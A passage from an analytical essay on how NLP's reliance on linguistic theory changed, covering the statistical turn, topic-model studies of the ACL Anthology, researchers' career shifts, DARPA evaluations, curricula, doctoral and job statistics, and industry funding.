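The first number measures how well the grammar fits the sentences. The second, called the prior, represents what the learner assumes before hearing any. A linguist who thinks some universal principle of grammar is innate can build it into the prior, take it out, and see how much difference it makes to learning. Johnson warned that this requires specific proposals, and that the details of a model greatly affect how well it works.

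Historical linguists built treebanks of their own. Santorini (2016) acknowledges in *Corpus annotation*, the manual for the Penn corpora of older English, that it owes much to the Penn Treebank's guidelines. In phonology, several researchers used probabilities to model how people learn sound patterns. Johnson thinks phonologists accepted such models more easily because they already knew Optimality Theory, in which a grammar's constraints compete and the best overall candidate wins.

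Some linguists had never believed in sharp categories. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, gives the example of English words ending in "-ing". In Jane Austen's "the collecting and transcribing all the riddles", "collecting" follows "the", like a noun, but takes an object directly, like a verb. Manning argues that the word is partly a noun and partly a verb. He also recalls that in 1994 Whitney Tabor used a small neural network to model how "kind of" changed from a phrase about types, as in "a kind of cloth", into a modifier, as in "kind of hungry".

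These studies are good evidence that linguistics kept developing while NLP changed. But they come mostly from the study of language learning, processing, sound and history, and much less from the theoretical syntax that inspired the early parsers.

### Neural networks and the problems of language

Manning used these examples in his 2015 presidential address to the ACL, which Nautilus reprinted as *Last Words* (2017). Neural networks were then spreading through NLP, and a machine learning researcher had compared the field to a rabbit in the headlights of neural networks. Manning replied that NLP is "the domain science of language technology", and that its problems remain whatever learning method people use. Somebody still has to decide what a system should represent and what counts as a good result. He named Universal Dependencies, which he was helping to develop, as an example of this design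 work.

Manning also thought that the dramatic gains from neural networks might be limited to signals such as speech and images. LLMs have since proved that wrong. His main argument does not depend on this forecast, but the argument has become harder to defend because designers can now let the network learn far more of the representation.

Opitz and colleagues wrote their defence of linguistics with LLMs in mind. They admit that linguistics is "no longer front and center" in building practical systems, and that many systems might look similar if it had never contributed, but they say much of the surrounding research would be missing. Their acronym RELIES stands for six areas in which they think NLP still depends on linguistics.

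| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Resources | Judgements by professional translators ranked translation systems correctly, while those of untrained online workers did not |
| Evaluation | Test sentences with reversed negation showed that most automatic measures of translation quality do not penalise the error enough |
| Low-resource settings | In some Indigenous languages of Canada, a single word can contain many meaningful parts, so a speech recogniser that treats words as its basic units keeps meeting new ones |
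| Interpretability | Researchers use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point to study what individual units of a network respond to |
| Explanation | Grammatical terms let researchers report exactly which constructions cause trouble, such as cleft sentences ("It was Chris who left") |
| Study of language | Parsers let linguists search a corpus for a grammatical pattern instead of a string of words |

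The examples differ in how much linguistics they need. Translators are experts in language but may know no linguistic theory. Opitz and colleagues deliberately define linguistics broadly enough to include translation and language teaching. The test sentences and the work on Indigenous languages are better evidence, because identifying the problem required knowing how negation or word formation works.

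### Annotation as service work

A sceptic can accept these examples and still think that linguists have been reduced to support staff. Once a manual exists, annotators can follow it without any interest in theory. Lancaster housewives annotated IBM's treebank, and Jelinek's group preferred them to linguists. The theory in a manual also stays fixed while linguists move on, and users can discard the parts they do not want. Most parsers trained on the Penn Treebank ignored its unpronounced subjects and other invisible elements, which were the most distinctive feature it took from generative grammar. Johnson similarly stopped using the richer structures of lexical-functional grammar when he found that he could compute the useful statistical features from ordinary phrase trees.

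Defenders can reply that writing the manual is linguistic research. The Penn team had to apply its categories to every sentence in the corpus, including those a theorist would have left out of a paper, and so discovered how poorly the distinction between arguments and adjuncts worked in real text. This is a result about grammar, and it came from the kind of test that Sparck Jones wanted computing to provide. UD's designers similarly had to decide what a subject or a head is in languages with very different grammars.

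This is a good answer to the claim that annotation involves no theory, but a weaker one to the complaint that current theory goes unused, because both projects mainly needed stable, easily applied categories. A syntactician with a new account of parasitic gaps, for example, would have had little reason to expect parser designers to read it.

The role of annotated data has also shrunk. LLMs learn most of their grammar from plain text. Opitz and colleagues looked for grammatical or semantic assumptions in the published training procedure for Meta's Llama 3.1 and found none. They still expect annotated structures to be useful for testing and interpreting such models, but say that for languages with plenty of data, the future of these structures in translation and question answering "remains to be seen".

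## When the research changed and who changed it

The four positions imply different dates. If statistical methods displaced linguistic theory, work on theory should have held up until they arrived in the late 1980s and then declined. If linguists and AI researchers had already parted, the decline should have started earlier. If pressure from sponsors drove the change, its main effect should have come after 1986, when DARPA's new speech programme began, and above all during the shared evaluations that followed. If linguistics only changed its role, its concepts should reappear in statistical work.

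Several groups of researchers have tried to date the shift using the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers. Some have also tracked individual authors, because dates alone don't show whether people in the field changed their minds or other people took over.

### Topics in 12,500 papers

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, analysed about 12,500 papers to trace the field from 1978 to 2006. A topic model is a statistical program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. It ignores word order, treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words, and adjusts both until they fit the papers well. The program does not name the topics, so the researchers chose the label "Unification" for a group that included "feature", "structure", "grammar", "constraints" and "unification".

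Their own judgement played a part too. They kept 36 of the 100 topics from a first run, chose starting words for ten more subjects, including computational semantics, and then ran the program again. The strength of a topic in a given year is its average share of that year's papers:

Share of topic z in year y = (sum of z's shares in the papers of year y) / (number of papers in year y)

Suppose a year has three papers, which are 60%, 30% and 0% about unification. The topic's share for that year is their average, 30%.

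The share of work on probabilistic models began to rise around 1988, well before the share on classification, which involves learning labels such as parts of speech. The share on semantics fell steeply from 1978 until 2001 and then levelled off. Work on syntactic structure peaked around 1985, and work on unification around 1990.

### What the dates support

The rise from 1988 fits the displacement account well. Hall and colleagues listed the ten papers from that year that were most strongly about probabilistic models or classification, including IBM's translation paper and Church's tagger. Six of the ten were about speech or by people who had already published on speech recognition. B. V. Sukhotin, who wrote one of the other four, described algorithms for deciphering in his title as "the Elements of a Linguistic Theory", so at least one early contributor thought of statistical work as linguistics.

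Only one of the ten papers appeared at the ACL's annual conference. Five were at Coling, three were at a conference on applied NLP, and one was in the field's journal. Hall and colleagues suggest that Coling may have been more open to new ideas. The methods seem to have come from electrical engineering, through meetings other than the ACL's.

The 1988 date does not quite fit the funding explanation, because it comes after DARPA's speech programme started but before MUC took its lasting form and ATIS began. The shared evaluations could have sustained the rise, but they cannot have started it.

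The decline of semantics is the best evidence for an earlier split, since it began ten years before the statistical papers. But much of what declined was not linguistic theory. The semantics total covers many topics, including Roger Schank's style of story understanding, labeled "Yale School Semantics", which was among those that fell. Schank's group had largely avoided grammar, so when its approach declined, knowledge-based AI shrank but linguists lost little that they had valued. Logical semantics, which is closer to linguistic theory, also declined.

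The starting point is also unreliable. The archive held far fewer papers from the 1970s than from later years, and its 1978 papers include the proceedings of a workshop called Theoretical Issues in Natural Language Processing. One such workshop could raise the share of semantics in a small collection.

The dates for the two grammar topics are evidence against an early and lasting split. Interest in syntactic structure was still growing until about 1985. As it declined, interest in unification, the basis of grammars such as HPSG, rose to a peak around 1990. Interest in grammar was therefore high just as statistical methods arrived, which fits memories of close cooperation in the 1980s and is what the displacement account predicts.

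However, a topic model can identify grammar only by its vocabulary. The most typical words for statistical parsing include "dependency", "treebank", "tree" and "head", which all come from the study of grammar. When a researcher stopped writing unification rules and began training a parser on the Penn Treebank, their papers moved from an older grammatical topic to statistical parsing. Part of the fall in the older topics is therefore a change in how people worked on syntax, as those who deny a lasting split would expect.

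The shares also depend on which meetings the archive covers. Speech recognition's share rose sharply between 1989 and 1994, the same years that DARPA held workshops for speech and language researchers. The Anthology includes the proceedings of those workshops. Because the shares add up to 100%, several hundred more pages about speech reduce the share of every other topic, even if researchers do as much work on grammar as before. If this were the whole explanation, grammar should have recovered after the workshops ended, but neither syntactic structure nor unification returned to its peak.

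### Counts of statistical papers

A simpler method is to count the statistical papers in the programme of each ACL meeting. Bob Moore and Fred Jelinek did this independently, and Church plotted their results together. The share of statistical papers rose so much that Church called the shift "striking (and no longer controversial)", with "no end in sight".

Moore and Jelinek had started on opposite sides, which makes their agreement more convincing. But Church knew of both surveys only through personal communications, so readers cannot easily check what either man counted as statistical.

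Their counts confirm that statistical methods took over the main conference. They do not measure how much linguistics the papers contained, because a parser trained on syntactic annotations and a trigram model, which uses none, both count as statistical. Church described the change as a move from rationalism to empiricism, which suggests that researchers' beliefs changed, but a count of methods cannot establish that.

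Hall and colleagues also compared the mix of topics at the ACL conference with that at EMNLP, the newcomers' conference. The two had once differed considerably, but by 2006 the differences had almost disappeared, as Church remembered.

### Conversion, departure and outnumbering

A field can become more statistical because its members adopt new methods, because those who prefer the old methods leave, or because newcomers outnumber them. All three can produce the same totals. In this invented example, a field starts with 60 researchers who write rules and 20 who use statistics.

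| What happens | Rule-writers afterwards | Statistical researchers afterwards | Statistical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Conversion: 20 rule-writers switch | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Departure: 40 rule-writers leave | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Outnumbering: 40 statistical researchers join | 60 | 60 | 50% |

Each of these would mean something different for linguistic theory. Converts have seen both methods and judged the new one better, at least for their purposes, and they may bring their knowledge of grammar to the new work. Departures would suggest that people felt unwelcome or lost their funding. If newcomers outnumbered the rule-writers, theory might seem to have collapsed even if it had as many supporters as ever.

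### Two converts

Eugene Charniak's conversion is the best documented. He trained under Marvin Minsky at MIT and spent about twenty years trying to give computers the common sense needed to understand language. *The Nature Of Life, The Nature Of Thinking* (Brown CS News, 2022) reports his example of the difficulty. He looks out of the window and says it must have rained last night, and his wife says no, she turned on the lawn sprinkler. To understand the exchange, a listener has to know that sprinklers make things wet, that Charniak saw wet ground, and that he wrongly concluded it had rained. Neither he nor anyone else could get a program to reason this way.

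Charniak and his colleagues had known about machine learning and rejected it. They reasoned that people are smarter than computers, so it was better to spend time teaching a computer than to let it teach itself. Charniak still thought this was "a very good argument" whose flaw was hard to find. At a DARPA meeting in 1988, a colleague told him that probabilities were the right way to think about language. At Brown, the mathematician Stuart Geman offered ideas about probability in AI, and Mark Johnson described attempts to learn grammar from large amounts of text. Charniak had never taken a course in probability theory, so he began to read about it.

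By about 1990 Charniak had reached what he called "the end of my tether" and gave up the old approach. He later called his career up to then "Before Statistical, or BS". Many of his peers were sceptical. After one of his first talks on the new work, Christopher Riesbeck of Northwestern University compared him to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, and Charniak replied that he would at least get some bananas.

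The exact date is uncertain. Charniak said that he switched at 47, which would be about 1993, since he was born in 1946, but Brown University gives 1992. He probably changed over several years. Memories like his are better evidence of motives than of dates, though he was recalling a risky decision after it had succeeded.

His motives mostly fit the displacement account. He had failed with one method and saw a better one. He heard the idea at a sponsor's meeting, but he mentioned no pressure from a sponsor. However, he abandoned mainly common-sense reasoning, which belonged much more to knowledge-based AI than to linguistic theory. His later work remained close to grammar, and his surname is among the typical words of the statistical parsing topic in a later study of the Anthology.

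Charniak was proud of the switch and said that such changes were "not common". Fernando Pereira's publications show a similar switch by someone who had worked directly on formal grammar. His *Grammars and Logics Of Partial Information* (1987) surveyed unification-based grammars and their connection with logic programming. The bibliography BibSLEIGH lists a 1990 paper by him on Prolog and language analysis, then a 1994 paper on language at a machine learning conference. Pereira also co-wrote two of the six papers that Hall and colleagues give as typical of probabilistic models, and the earlier one also dates from 1994.

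Fernando Pereira's honours changed with his work. The main American society for AI elected him a fellow in 1991 for contributions that included computational linguistics, according to Google Research's profile, *Fernando Pereira*. The Association for Computing Machinery made him a fellow in 2010, citing "machine-learning models of natural language and biological sequences", according to another profile, also titled *Fernando Pereira*.

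In 2000, Pereira wrote that research on language had been divided between Chomsky's tradition and Shannon's for the previous forty years, or since about 1960. He therefore did not think the statistical revival had caused the split. He hoped to combine the two traditions and saw adopting statistics as a way to end the division.

Johnson had a similar history. He wrote a 1990 paper with Martin Kay, one of the inventors of unification, that Hall and colleagues list as an example of computational semantics, and he later worked on statistical parsers. Mitchell Marcus wrote a parser based on Chomsky's theory and later directed the Penn Treebank. These people are prominent, however, and biographers and prize committees do not record the careers of those who tried statistics and gave up. The few cases here show that some experts in grammar switched to statistics, but not how many.

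### Following authors from topic to topic

Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, tried to trace such movements for everyone at once. Their collection had about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors, from 1965 to 2008, but they dropped the papers from before 1980 because there were too few. They again used a topic model, kept 73 of its topics, and assigned each paper to every topic that made up at least a tenth of it. They then counted everyone who wrote the paper as working on those topics in the year it was published.

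To divide the history into periods, they counted how many people worked on each pair of topics in each year and looked for years with similar patterns. This gave four epochs:

| Years | Character |
|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Language understanding, grammar formalisms, dialogue and dictionaries |
| 1989–1994 | MUC, ATIS and DARPA's workshops |
| 1995–2001 | Transition, in which no year closely resembled any other |
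| 2002–2008 | Statistical translation, dependency parsing, sentiment analysis and work on many languages |

The boundary at the end of 1988 is good evidence that the evaluations were important, since nobody gave the program their dates. The evidence is not wholly independent, because the archive includes the evaluations' proceedings, and topics such as ATIS exist only because of the evaluations. A large set of papers on new tasks was bound to make those years look different.

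Anderson and colleagues then counted the authors who worked on one topic in one three-year window and another in the next. In the early 1980s, people mostly moved from the older work on language understanding to what the study calls classic linguistic topics, such as unification, syntactic theory and formal semantics. Towards 1990 they began moving into the government-sponsored tasks. From there, some went on to early probabilistic work, such as part-of-speech tagging, and others to methods of evaluation and experiment.

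By the mid-1990s, researchers were also moving into a group of tasks in which linguists supplied the correct labels and a program learned to reproduce them. The earliest was finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, which drew researchers who had taken part in MUC. Their move is the clearest sign in the author data of the change that defenders of linguistics describe, from writing rules to preparing data.

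The study concludes that the evaluations were a "major bridge" between the older linguistic topics and modern probabilistic ones. Its method links only adjacent time windows, so it can't show that the same people made the whole move, which the word "bridge" suggests. If Ann moves from unification to ATIS in 1989 and Bob moves from ATIS to statistical parsing in 1993, the diagrams look the same as if one person had made both moves.

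An author could also be counted as moving without coming to prefer statistical methods. The flow would include someone who kept writing about syntax and added a paper on tagging, or someone who entered MUC with hand-written patterns, as the builders of FASTUS did. The counts therefore show that many authors changed or widened their subjects, which makes Charniak look less unusual, but they cannot show how many came to believe that statistics was the better approach.

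### The arrivals of 1989

Anderson and colleagues looked at the 50 most prolific authors among those who first appeared in the archive in 1989. Half were speech recognition researchers, and 16 of those 25 never published at the ACL's conferences again after the evaluations ended. The other 9 stayed, mostly by adapting their work to text and other NLP topics.

The study concludes that "a large percentage" of the incoming speech scientists remained, but only nine of the 25 (36%) did. The true proportion was probably even lower, because the figures cover only the most productive entrants in a single year, and authors who stayed longer had more time to accumulate papers. A minority can still have a lasting influence, particularly if its members bring methods that others want to learn.

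These results support the funding explanation. The speech researchers started coming to ACL meetings when DARPA began holding joint workshops, which it strongly encouraged the people it funded to attend, and most stopped coming when the workshops ended. Jelinek's group had shown long before that the methods worked, but that alone had not brought so many speech researchers to the meetings.

Anderson and colleagues also measured how many established authors, those with at least ten papers, stayed from one three-year period to the next. They divided the number who published in both periods by the number who published in either. If 60 authors publish in the first period, 70 in the second, and 40 in both, the result is 40/90, or about 0.44. The figure rose sharply during the evaluations, dropped when they ended, and settled above its early-1980s level. It rose again after 2002.

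They take this as a sign that government sponsorship did the field lasting good. Another possible reason is that an extra workshop nearly every year gave people more chances to publish, and so to be counted as still present. This would explain the rise during the evaluations but not why the figure stayed fairly high afterwards.

The best-documented departure in these data is of engineers who used statistical methods. There is no comparable count of linguists who left. An author who stops publishing in the Anthology may have retired, joined a company or gone back to linguistics journals. Many linguists had never published there, so the Anthology would not show their loss of interest in computing. More recently, NLP researchers have also sent work to machine learning conferences that the Anthology does not cover.

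### The growth of the field

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) report in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* that 715 people published in ACL venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, about 25 times as many. More people published in 2022 alone than in the entire collection that Anderson and colleagues studied, which spanned more than four decades. If each 1980 author had one successor doing the same kind of work in 2022, those successors would make up only 4% of that year's authors.

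A falling share is therefore weak evidence that people abandoned a subject. Suppose grammar takes up 20% of 100 papers in one year and 5% of 1,000 in a later year. Its share has fallen by three-quarters, but the amount of work on it has grown from the equivalent of 20 papers to 50. The speciality might seem healthy to the people working in it while others hardly notice it.

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. The older ones remembered a field centred on a few American institutions, where "everybody knew each other". DARPA supplied "patient money" without asking for deliverables, and a demonstration succeeded if it did something no machine had done before. After the statistical revolution, the community grew so much that this informal way of judging work stopped working. Some interviewees thought that standard tests came in with the methods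 of statistics and machine learning. Others saw the tests as a way to track progress once researchers could no longer do so through people they knew.

If the latter are right, the field's size helped create the culture of evaluation that the funding account treats as a cause. The interviewees also placed the rise of standard tests in the late 1990s and early 2000s, up to a decade after MUC and ATIS. One credited Anthony Tether, who became director of DARPA in 2001, with insisting on yearly measurements. Others named Charles Wayne, whose programme began in 1986. The contests evidently came first, and the habit of judging ordinary papers by the scores they reported took longer to spread.

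Most of the growth came from the mid-2010s on, when neural networks were taking over and the number of first-time authors began to increase exponentially. Newcomers may explain why linguistic theory is hard to find in the field today, but not why its share fell in the early 1990s, when the community was still small. The new authors also concentrated on fewer methods. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the Anthology cited BERT, a neural language model that Google had released in 2018, although not all used it.

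The effect of researchers converting to statistical methods is hard to separate completely from the effect of newcomers outnumbering those who held to the older approach, because converts taught some of the newcomers. According to Brown CS News, Charniak made probability a focus of his lectures soon after 1990, and one of his students, Michael Littman, later worked with him on using probabilities to identify parts of speech. Students who began with such a course had no older approach to give up.

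The interviews contain one report of linguists leaving NLP. A participant said that colleagues from linguistics departments had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. The participant was discussing neural networks, so the report may be weak evidence about the 1990s. It is also second-hand, and the study was unlikely to reach linguists who had left, because Gururaja and colleagues required participants to have at least three publications in the field or in neighbouring ones. They acknowledge that their participants are mostly people who succeeded and stayed. Only 4% worked outside the United States. None of these studies asked linguists who left early, who might explain what happened differently.

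### A statistical search for causes

In *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of such changes. They used programs to find mentions of tasks, methods, datasets and metrics (ways of scoring a system) in 55,366 papers from 1979 to 2022. For 16 tasks, such as machine translation, they calculated how fast the task's share of all papers changed. If translation rose from 4% of papers to 10% over ten years, the value would be 0.6 percentage points a year. They also calculated the change in the number of sentences that mentioned both translation and, say, a particular method. They then used a causal discovery algorithm to look for cause and effect among these quantities.

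They conclude that tasks and methods are the main drivers of research, followed by datasets, and that metrics have minimal impact. For machine translation between 1990 and 2002, the leading method was statistical models. This looks like support for the displacement account over the funding one, but the numbers are too close to rank. Here are the leading entries of each kind for translation in that period:

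| Kind | Entry | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Statistical models | 0.2505 |
| Metric | Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text | 0.2504 |
| Dataset | WordNet, a database of word meanings | 0.2497 |
| Task | Language generation | 0.2492 |

The top method scores 0.0001 higher than the top metric. The programs that found the mentions also made errors, scoring 0.77 and 0.78 on a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers. With errors of that size in the input, a difference of 0.0001 is too small to establish a main cause.

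The measure of change ignores direction, so a method that researchers suddenly stop mentioning scores the same as one they suddenly take up. For example, statistical models and a grammar could both score high, even though researchers were adopting the models and abandoning the grammar.

More seriously, the analysis leaves out funding and the institutions where authors worked, as Pramanick and colleagues acknowledge. If DARPA pays for translation research and favours statistical methods, papers on translation and mentions of statistical models will increase together, and an algorithm without funding data may identify the method as the cause. The researchers tested for hidden causes by adding random noise to their measurements, and the result held. But a sponsor pushes the task and the method in the same direction, which random noise does not do.

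The low score for metrics does not refute the funding explanation either, because that explanation concerns the demand that researchers report a score, whichever metric they use. If nearly every paper on a task reported precision and recall throughout a period, mentions of them would hardly change. The analysis would then find almost no effect, even if the demand for scores determined who got published.

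The study cannot establish when the shift happened, because Pramanick and colleagues chose the boundaries of their periods and put one between 1989 and 1990. The first papers in the shift to statistical methods belong to the earlier period, which had too few papers on translation to analyse.

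## What changed in computer science departments

After the statistical turn, how much linguistics NLP students learned depended on their courses, and what they later worked on depended partly on the jobs and rewards open to them. Surveys provide fairly good counts of degrees and jobs, but most of the evidence about teaching comes from people describing their own courses or complaining about what students don't know.

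### What graduates know about language

Church complained in 2011 that universities were producing computational linguists who knew one narrow area very deeply, such as machine learning or statistical translation, but might never have heard of standard topics in syntax. One was equi, the pattern in "Jack wants to go to the store", where Jack does both the wanting and the going. Another was island constraints, which explain why English speakers can ask "What did Ann say that Bob bought?" but not "What did Ann hear the rumour that Bob bought?"

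Church thought these gaps would hurt the students' own research. Some of them were writing programs to identify which expressions in a text refer to the same person. In "John admires him", "him" cannot be John, and syntacticians have a rule for this based on c-command, a relation between positions in a sentence's syntax tree. A student who doesn't know the rule may have to rediscover it. Church wanted anyone who presented a conference paper to know how formal linguists treat its topic.

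Church had helped introduce statistical methods, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate their drawbacks. But he did not test or survey any students, and he offered no evidence that earlier graduates had known more.

He checked three leading textbooks, published between 1999 and 2008, to see whether students would learn why earlier critics had objected to the methods that were now popular. None mentioned John Pierce, who chaired the ALPAC committee, and only one mentioned Marvin Minsky's criticism of early neural networks. Chomsky was cited more, with 27 references in the index of Jurafsky and Martin's 2000 textbook and 10 in that of Manning and Schütze's 1999 textbook. Both books noted that his objections had turned people away from statistical models, then moved on quickly to the revival of those models.

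Anyone can verify these findings, but they concern the history of a debate and do not show that the textbooks left out linguistics. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook covered phonology, one of the subjects Church wanted students to learn. He accepted that no textbook could cover everything on his list and suggested that computational linguists work with colleagues in other departments to fill the gaps.

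Ten years later, Church and Liberman reported that computational linguistics courses were dropping many topics to make room for current methods. This is plausible, since course hours are limited and neural networks take up many of them, but Church and Liberman did not say which topics had gone or how many courses had dropped them. They also worried that end-to-end systems encouraged young researchers to think too much about designing and training networks and too little about what other disciplines had found.

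### Courses in the 2020s

Teachers writing about their own courses confirm the pressure to update them. Pado and Pampel (2026) say in *Linguistics to LLMs* that LLM-based methods are replacing older approaches so fast that curricula have to change. They rebuilt a course's existing section on digital assistants around chatbots. The University of Latvia has developed two language technology modules, which *Teaching NLP in the AI Era* (2026) presents as training for people who will apply LLMs at work. The skills it calls essential include measuring accuracy, fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and processing sensitive data on an organisation's own computers, all of which a student could learn without studying grammar.

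Montclair State University in New Jersey protected the older material by giving it a separate graduate course. *From Mixed Backgrounds to NLP Skills* (Barak and Feldman, 2026) describes the university's master's programme in computational linguistics, which accepts graduates in any subject. The university used to teach undergraduates and graduate students together in one NLP course. As more graduate students enrolled in computational linguistics and data science, it divided the material into four courses. The first graduate course covers classical methods and changes little, while the second covers neural networks and changes every year. A seminar with changing topics covers other new developments. Students who lack linguistics, programming or mathematics can take separate courses in those subjects.

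TU Darmstadt in Germany offers a single course aimed at computer scientists. Its approach to linguistics is quite different:

| | Montclair State, master's programme | TU Darmstadt, one course |
|---|---|---|
| Background expected | A degree in any subject | Programming, data structures, algorithms and elementary probability |
| Linguistics | A separate introductory course for students who need one | "Linguistic analysis – fundamentals", one topic among several |
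| Older methods | A full course | N-gram models |
| Neural methods | A full course, and often the seminar | Neural networks and the foundations of LLMs |
| Evaluation | Part of every course, with an emphasis on analysing errors | How to evaluate different tasks, and how not to evaluate LLMs |

TU Darmstadt requires no prior linguistics, and its list of main topics has no separate entry for phonology, parsing or meaning. Jurafsky and Martin's 2000 textbook covered phonology and speech as well as text. This difference does not necessarily show a decline, because a large textbook contains more than one course can teach, and a lecturer in 2000 might have skipped the same chapters.

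Since Church wrote, statistical methods have also come to make up much of the older material that teachers have to defend. N-gram models, which helped push grammar out of speech recognition, are now the older method on the Darmstadt list. Montclair State's undergraduate course still includes naive Bayes, which multiplies word ratios and which Church criticised for ignoring what a word applies to.

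Lecturers who ran introductory courses in Australia and India argue for teaching such methods in *Striking a Balance between Classical and Deep Learning Approaches* (2024). They accept that the older methods no longer give the best results, but say that learning them helps students understand the problems of NLP and even neural networks themselves. Barak and Feldman's students also reported that working through an algorithm by hand on a little data helped them connect the properties of a language to the behaviour of a model. Both reports are classroom impressions, and neither had a comparison group.

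Some new courses give linguistics a larger role. In autumn 2025 one university began an undergraduate course on discourse (how sentences form a connected text) and language generation. According to *Which course?* (2026), both linguistics and computer science students can take it, and its designers wanted to integrate theory closely with practical work. Colorado State University says its computer science course on NLP "blends computer science and linguistics". UMBC's *University Syllabi* lists several universities' courses that combine linguistics with AI, including one at Arizona that draws on most branches of linguistics.

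Linguistics is therefore still taught in some NLP courses. But these examples cannot show what a typical student learns, because people who publish papers about their courses probably care more about teaching than most, and those who combine two fields have more to write about.

### Degrees in computing and linguistics

The figures for degrees are much more reliable. The Computing Research Association's annual Taulbee Survey covers North American departments that award doctorates in computing. On average, 73% of the American departments reply, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Among 63 departments that replied every year, the *Taulbee Survey 2025* counted 897 doctorates in computer science in 2020 and 1,351 in 2025, a rise of about half. The growth may not last, because new doctoral enrolments fell by 15% in 2025.

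AI and machine learning together form the most popular speciality. They accounted for more than a quarter of computing doctorates in 2022–23, according to the Computing Research Association's *The CRA Taulbee Survey*. That figure does not show how many of the graduates worked on language or how many knew any linguistics.

Linguistics is a far smaller field than computer science. The Linguistic Society of America's *The State of Linguistics in Higher Education* (2021) lists 1,377 American doctorates for 2011–2015 (about 275 a year) and 938 for the next four years (about 235 a year). But the number of doctoral students had grown from 2001 to 2015, when statistical methods already dominated NLP. The statistical turn evidently did not stop people from studying linguistics, though some of them might have gone into computational work if it had used more theory.

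The difference in size matters more than the recent dip. Departments that replied to the 2025 computing survey awarded 2,198 doctorates. If a quarter of these were in AI and machine learning, as in 2022–23, that makes about 550, more than twice the yearly total for all of linguistics in the late 2010s. Even if every linguistics graduate had gone into NLP, they could easily have been a minority there.

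University posts in linguistics have not collapsed either. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Linguistics Departments* estimates that American departments employed 1,800 people in autumn 2023, compared with 1,850 in its 2017 survey. The total hardly changed, even though the average department shrank from 13.8 people to 11, because the later survey covered more departments.

Linguistics departments hired 100 permanent staff for 2023–24, after losing an average of 130 a year over the previous two years. Retirement accounted for 62% of those losses. Among heads of department, 38% thought their number of tenured and tenure-track posts had fallen since 2020, while 24% thought it had risen. Even so, 61% were optimistic about the future of linguistics at their university, a share matched only by musicology among the 14 disciplines surveyed.

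These figures do not support the link some people draw between AI and any trouble in linguistics. The humanities as a whole are shrinking in the United States. Higher Ed Dive reports that colleges awarded 164,847 bachelor's degrees in the humanities in 2025, the fewest since 1991 and nearly a third below the 2012 peak. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences suggests that students worry about finding work, that standardised testing has affected humanities subjects at school, and that fewer young people want to teach. Linguistics may have been less affected, since about 70% of its department heads thought undergraduate enrolments had held steady or risen between 2020 and 2023.

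### Jobs in companies and posts in universities

Most people with new doctorates in computing leave academia. In 2025, American departments knew what kind of work 1,515 of their 2,093 doctoral graduates had found. Of these, 935 (62%) had joined companies and 488 (32%) had academic jobs. Because the other 578 are unaccounted for, the share of all graduates who joined companies could be anywhere from 45%, if none of them did, to 72%, if all of them did.

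This share is high but has not risen steadily. Among the departments that replied every year, it was 60% in 2020, 63% in 2022, 55% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The longer trend looks stronger for AI. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), 70% of people with new doctorates relevant to AI took private-sector jobs in 2023, a much higher share than two decades earlier. That group includes some mathematicians, so it does not match the computing survey exactly.

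Linguists have mostly stayed in education. A federal estimate for 2018 covered roughly 5,000 people with linguistics doctorates, of whom 78% worked in educational institutions and 20% in business. These figures include people at every stage of their careers, whereas the computing figures are for first jobs. The gap is still large enough to suggest that computing students have more reason than linguistics students to choose a thesis topic with a company in mind.

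Researchers who stay in universities no longer have one obvious department. Church and Liberman write that computational linguistics was at times closer to linguistics but is now closer to computer science, especially machine learning. Some researchers work in newer units. David Jurgens, who studies where NLP researchers publish, belongs to the University of Michigan's School of Information. At New York University, Samuel Bowman has held positions in data science, computer science and linguistics at the same time. Joint posts like his keep a formal link between the fields, but individual examples can't show how common such posts are.

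Data science programmes have also changed who takes NLP courses. At Montclair State, students from computational linguistics, computer science and data science enter the first graduate course with very uneven preparation. This is one reason the university teaches linguistics separately, which gives newcomers a proper introduction to the subject but also allows the main NLP courses to spend less time on it.

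### Company money in NLP research

Companies also influence people who remain in universities. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, searched 78,187 papers in the ACL Anthology for authors who worked at any of 100 large technology companies. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 1.5% in 1995 to 5% in 2017 and 14% in 2022. The share was higher at the main conferences. At EMNLP, for example, one paper in four had such an author by 2019–2021.

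The real figures are probably higher, because the list left out private organisations such as OpenAI and Hugging Face. The early figures are also less reliable, because the search for the largest companies of the 2020s may have missed older industrial laboratories, and errors in scanned papers hid some affiliations. IBM and Bell Labs had leading roles in the statistical turn, so the low figure for 1995 does not show that companies were unimportant to it. The evidence for the steep rise after 2017 is much stronger, and that rise came long after linguistic theory had lost its central place.

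To find out about money, Abdalla and colleagues picked one author from each paper at the ACL's 2022 conference and looked up their CVs and web pages. They ended up with 681 people, and found large differences between regions:

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who worked for a company | 35% | 31% | 19% |
| Academic staff who had received company funding | 72% | 69% | 38% |
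| Students with a company scholarship or internship | 81% | 75% | 65% |

The last two rows cover only people with information online, and those with company ties may be more or less likely than others to publish a CV. A second person checked 20 of the authors and agreed with the first about company grants 85% of the time and about internships 71% of the time. The difference between American and European academic staff is too large for such errors to explain easily. The smaller gap among students may mean that Europe is becoming more like the United States, but data from one conference are not enough to establish a trend.

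None of these findings measures the place of linguistics. Abdalla and colleagues recorded who paid researchers, but not whether the money changed what they studied. Companies also had different interests. The software company SAP published mainly on meaning, including how to tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word, while Salesforce concentrated on dialogue and Google's parent company on translation. If company money were driving linguistics out, Europe should have kept more linguistics than the United States. That comparison would be worth making, but courses such as those in Latvia and New Jersey suggest that the answer will not be simple.

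### Why quick results pay

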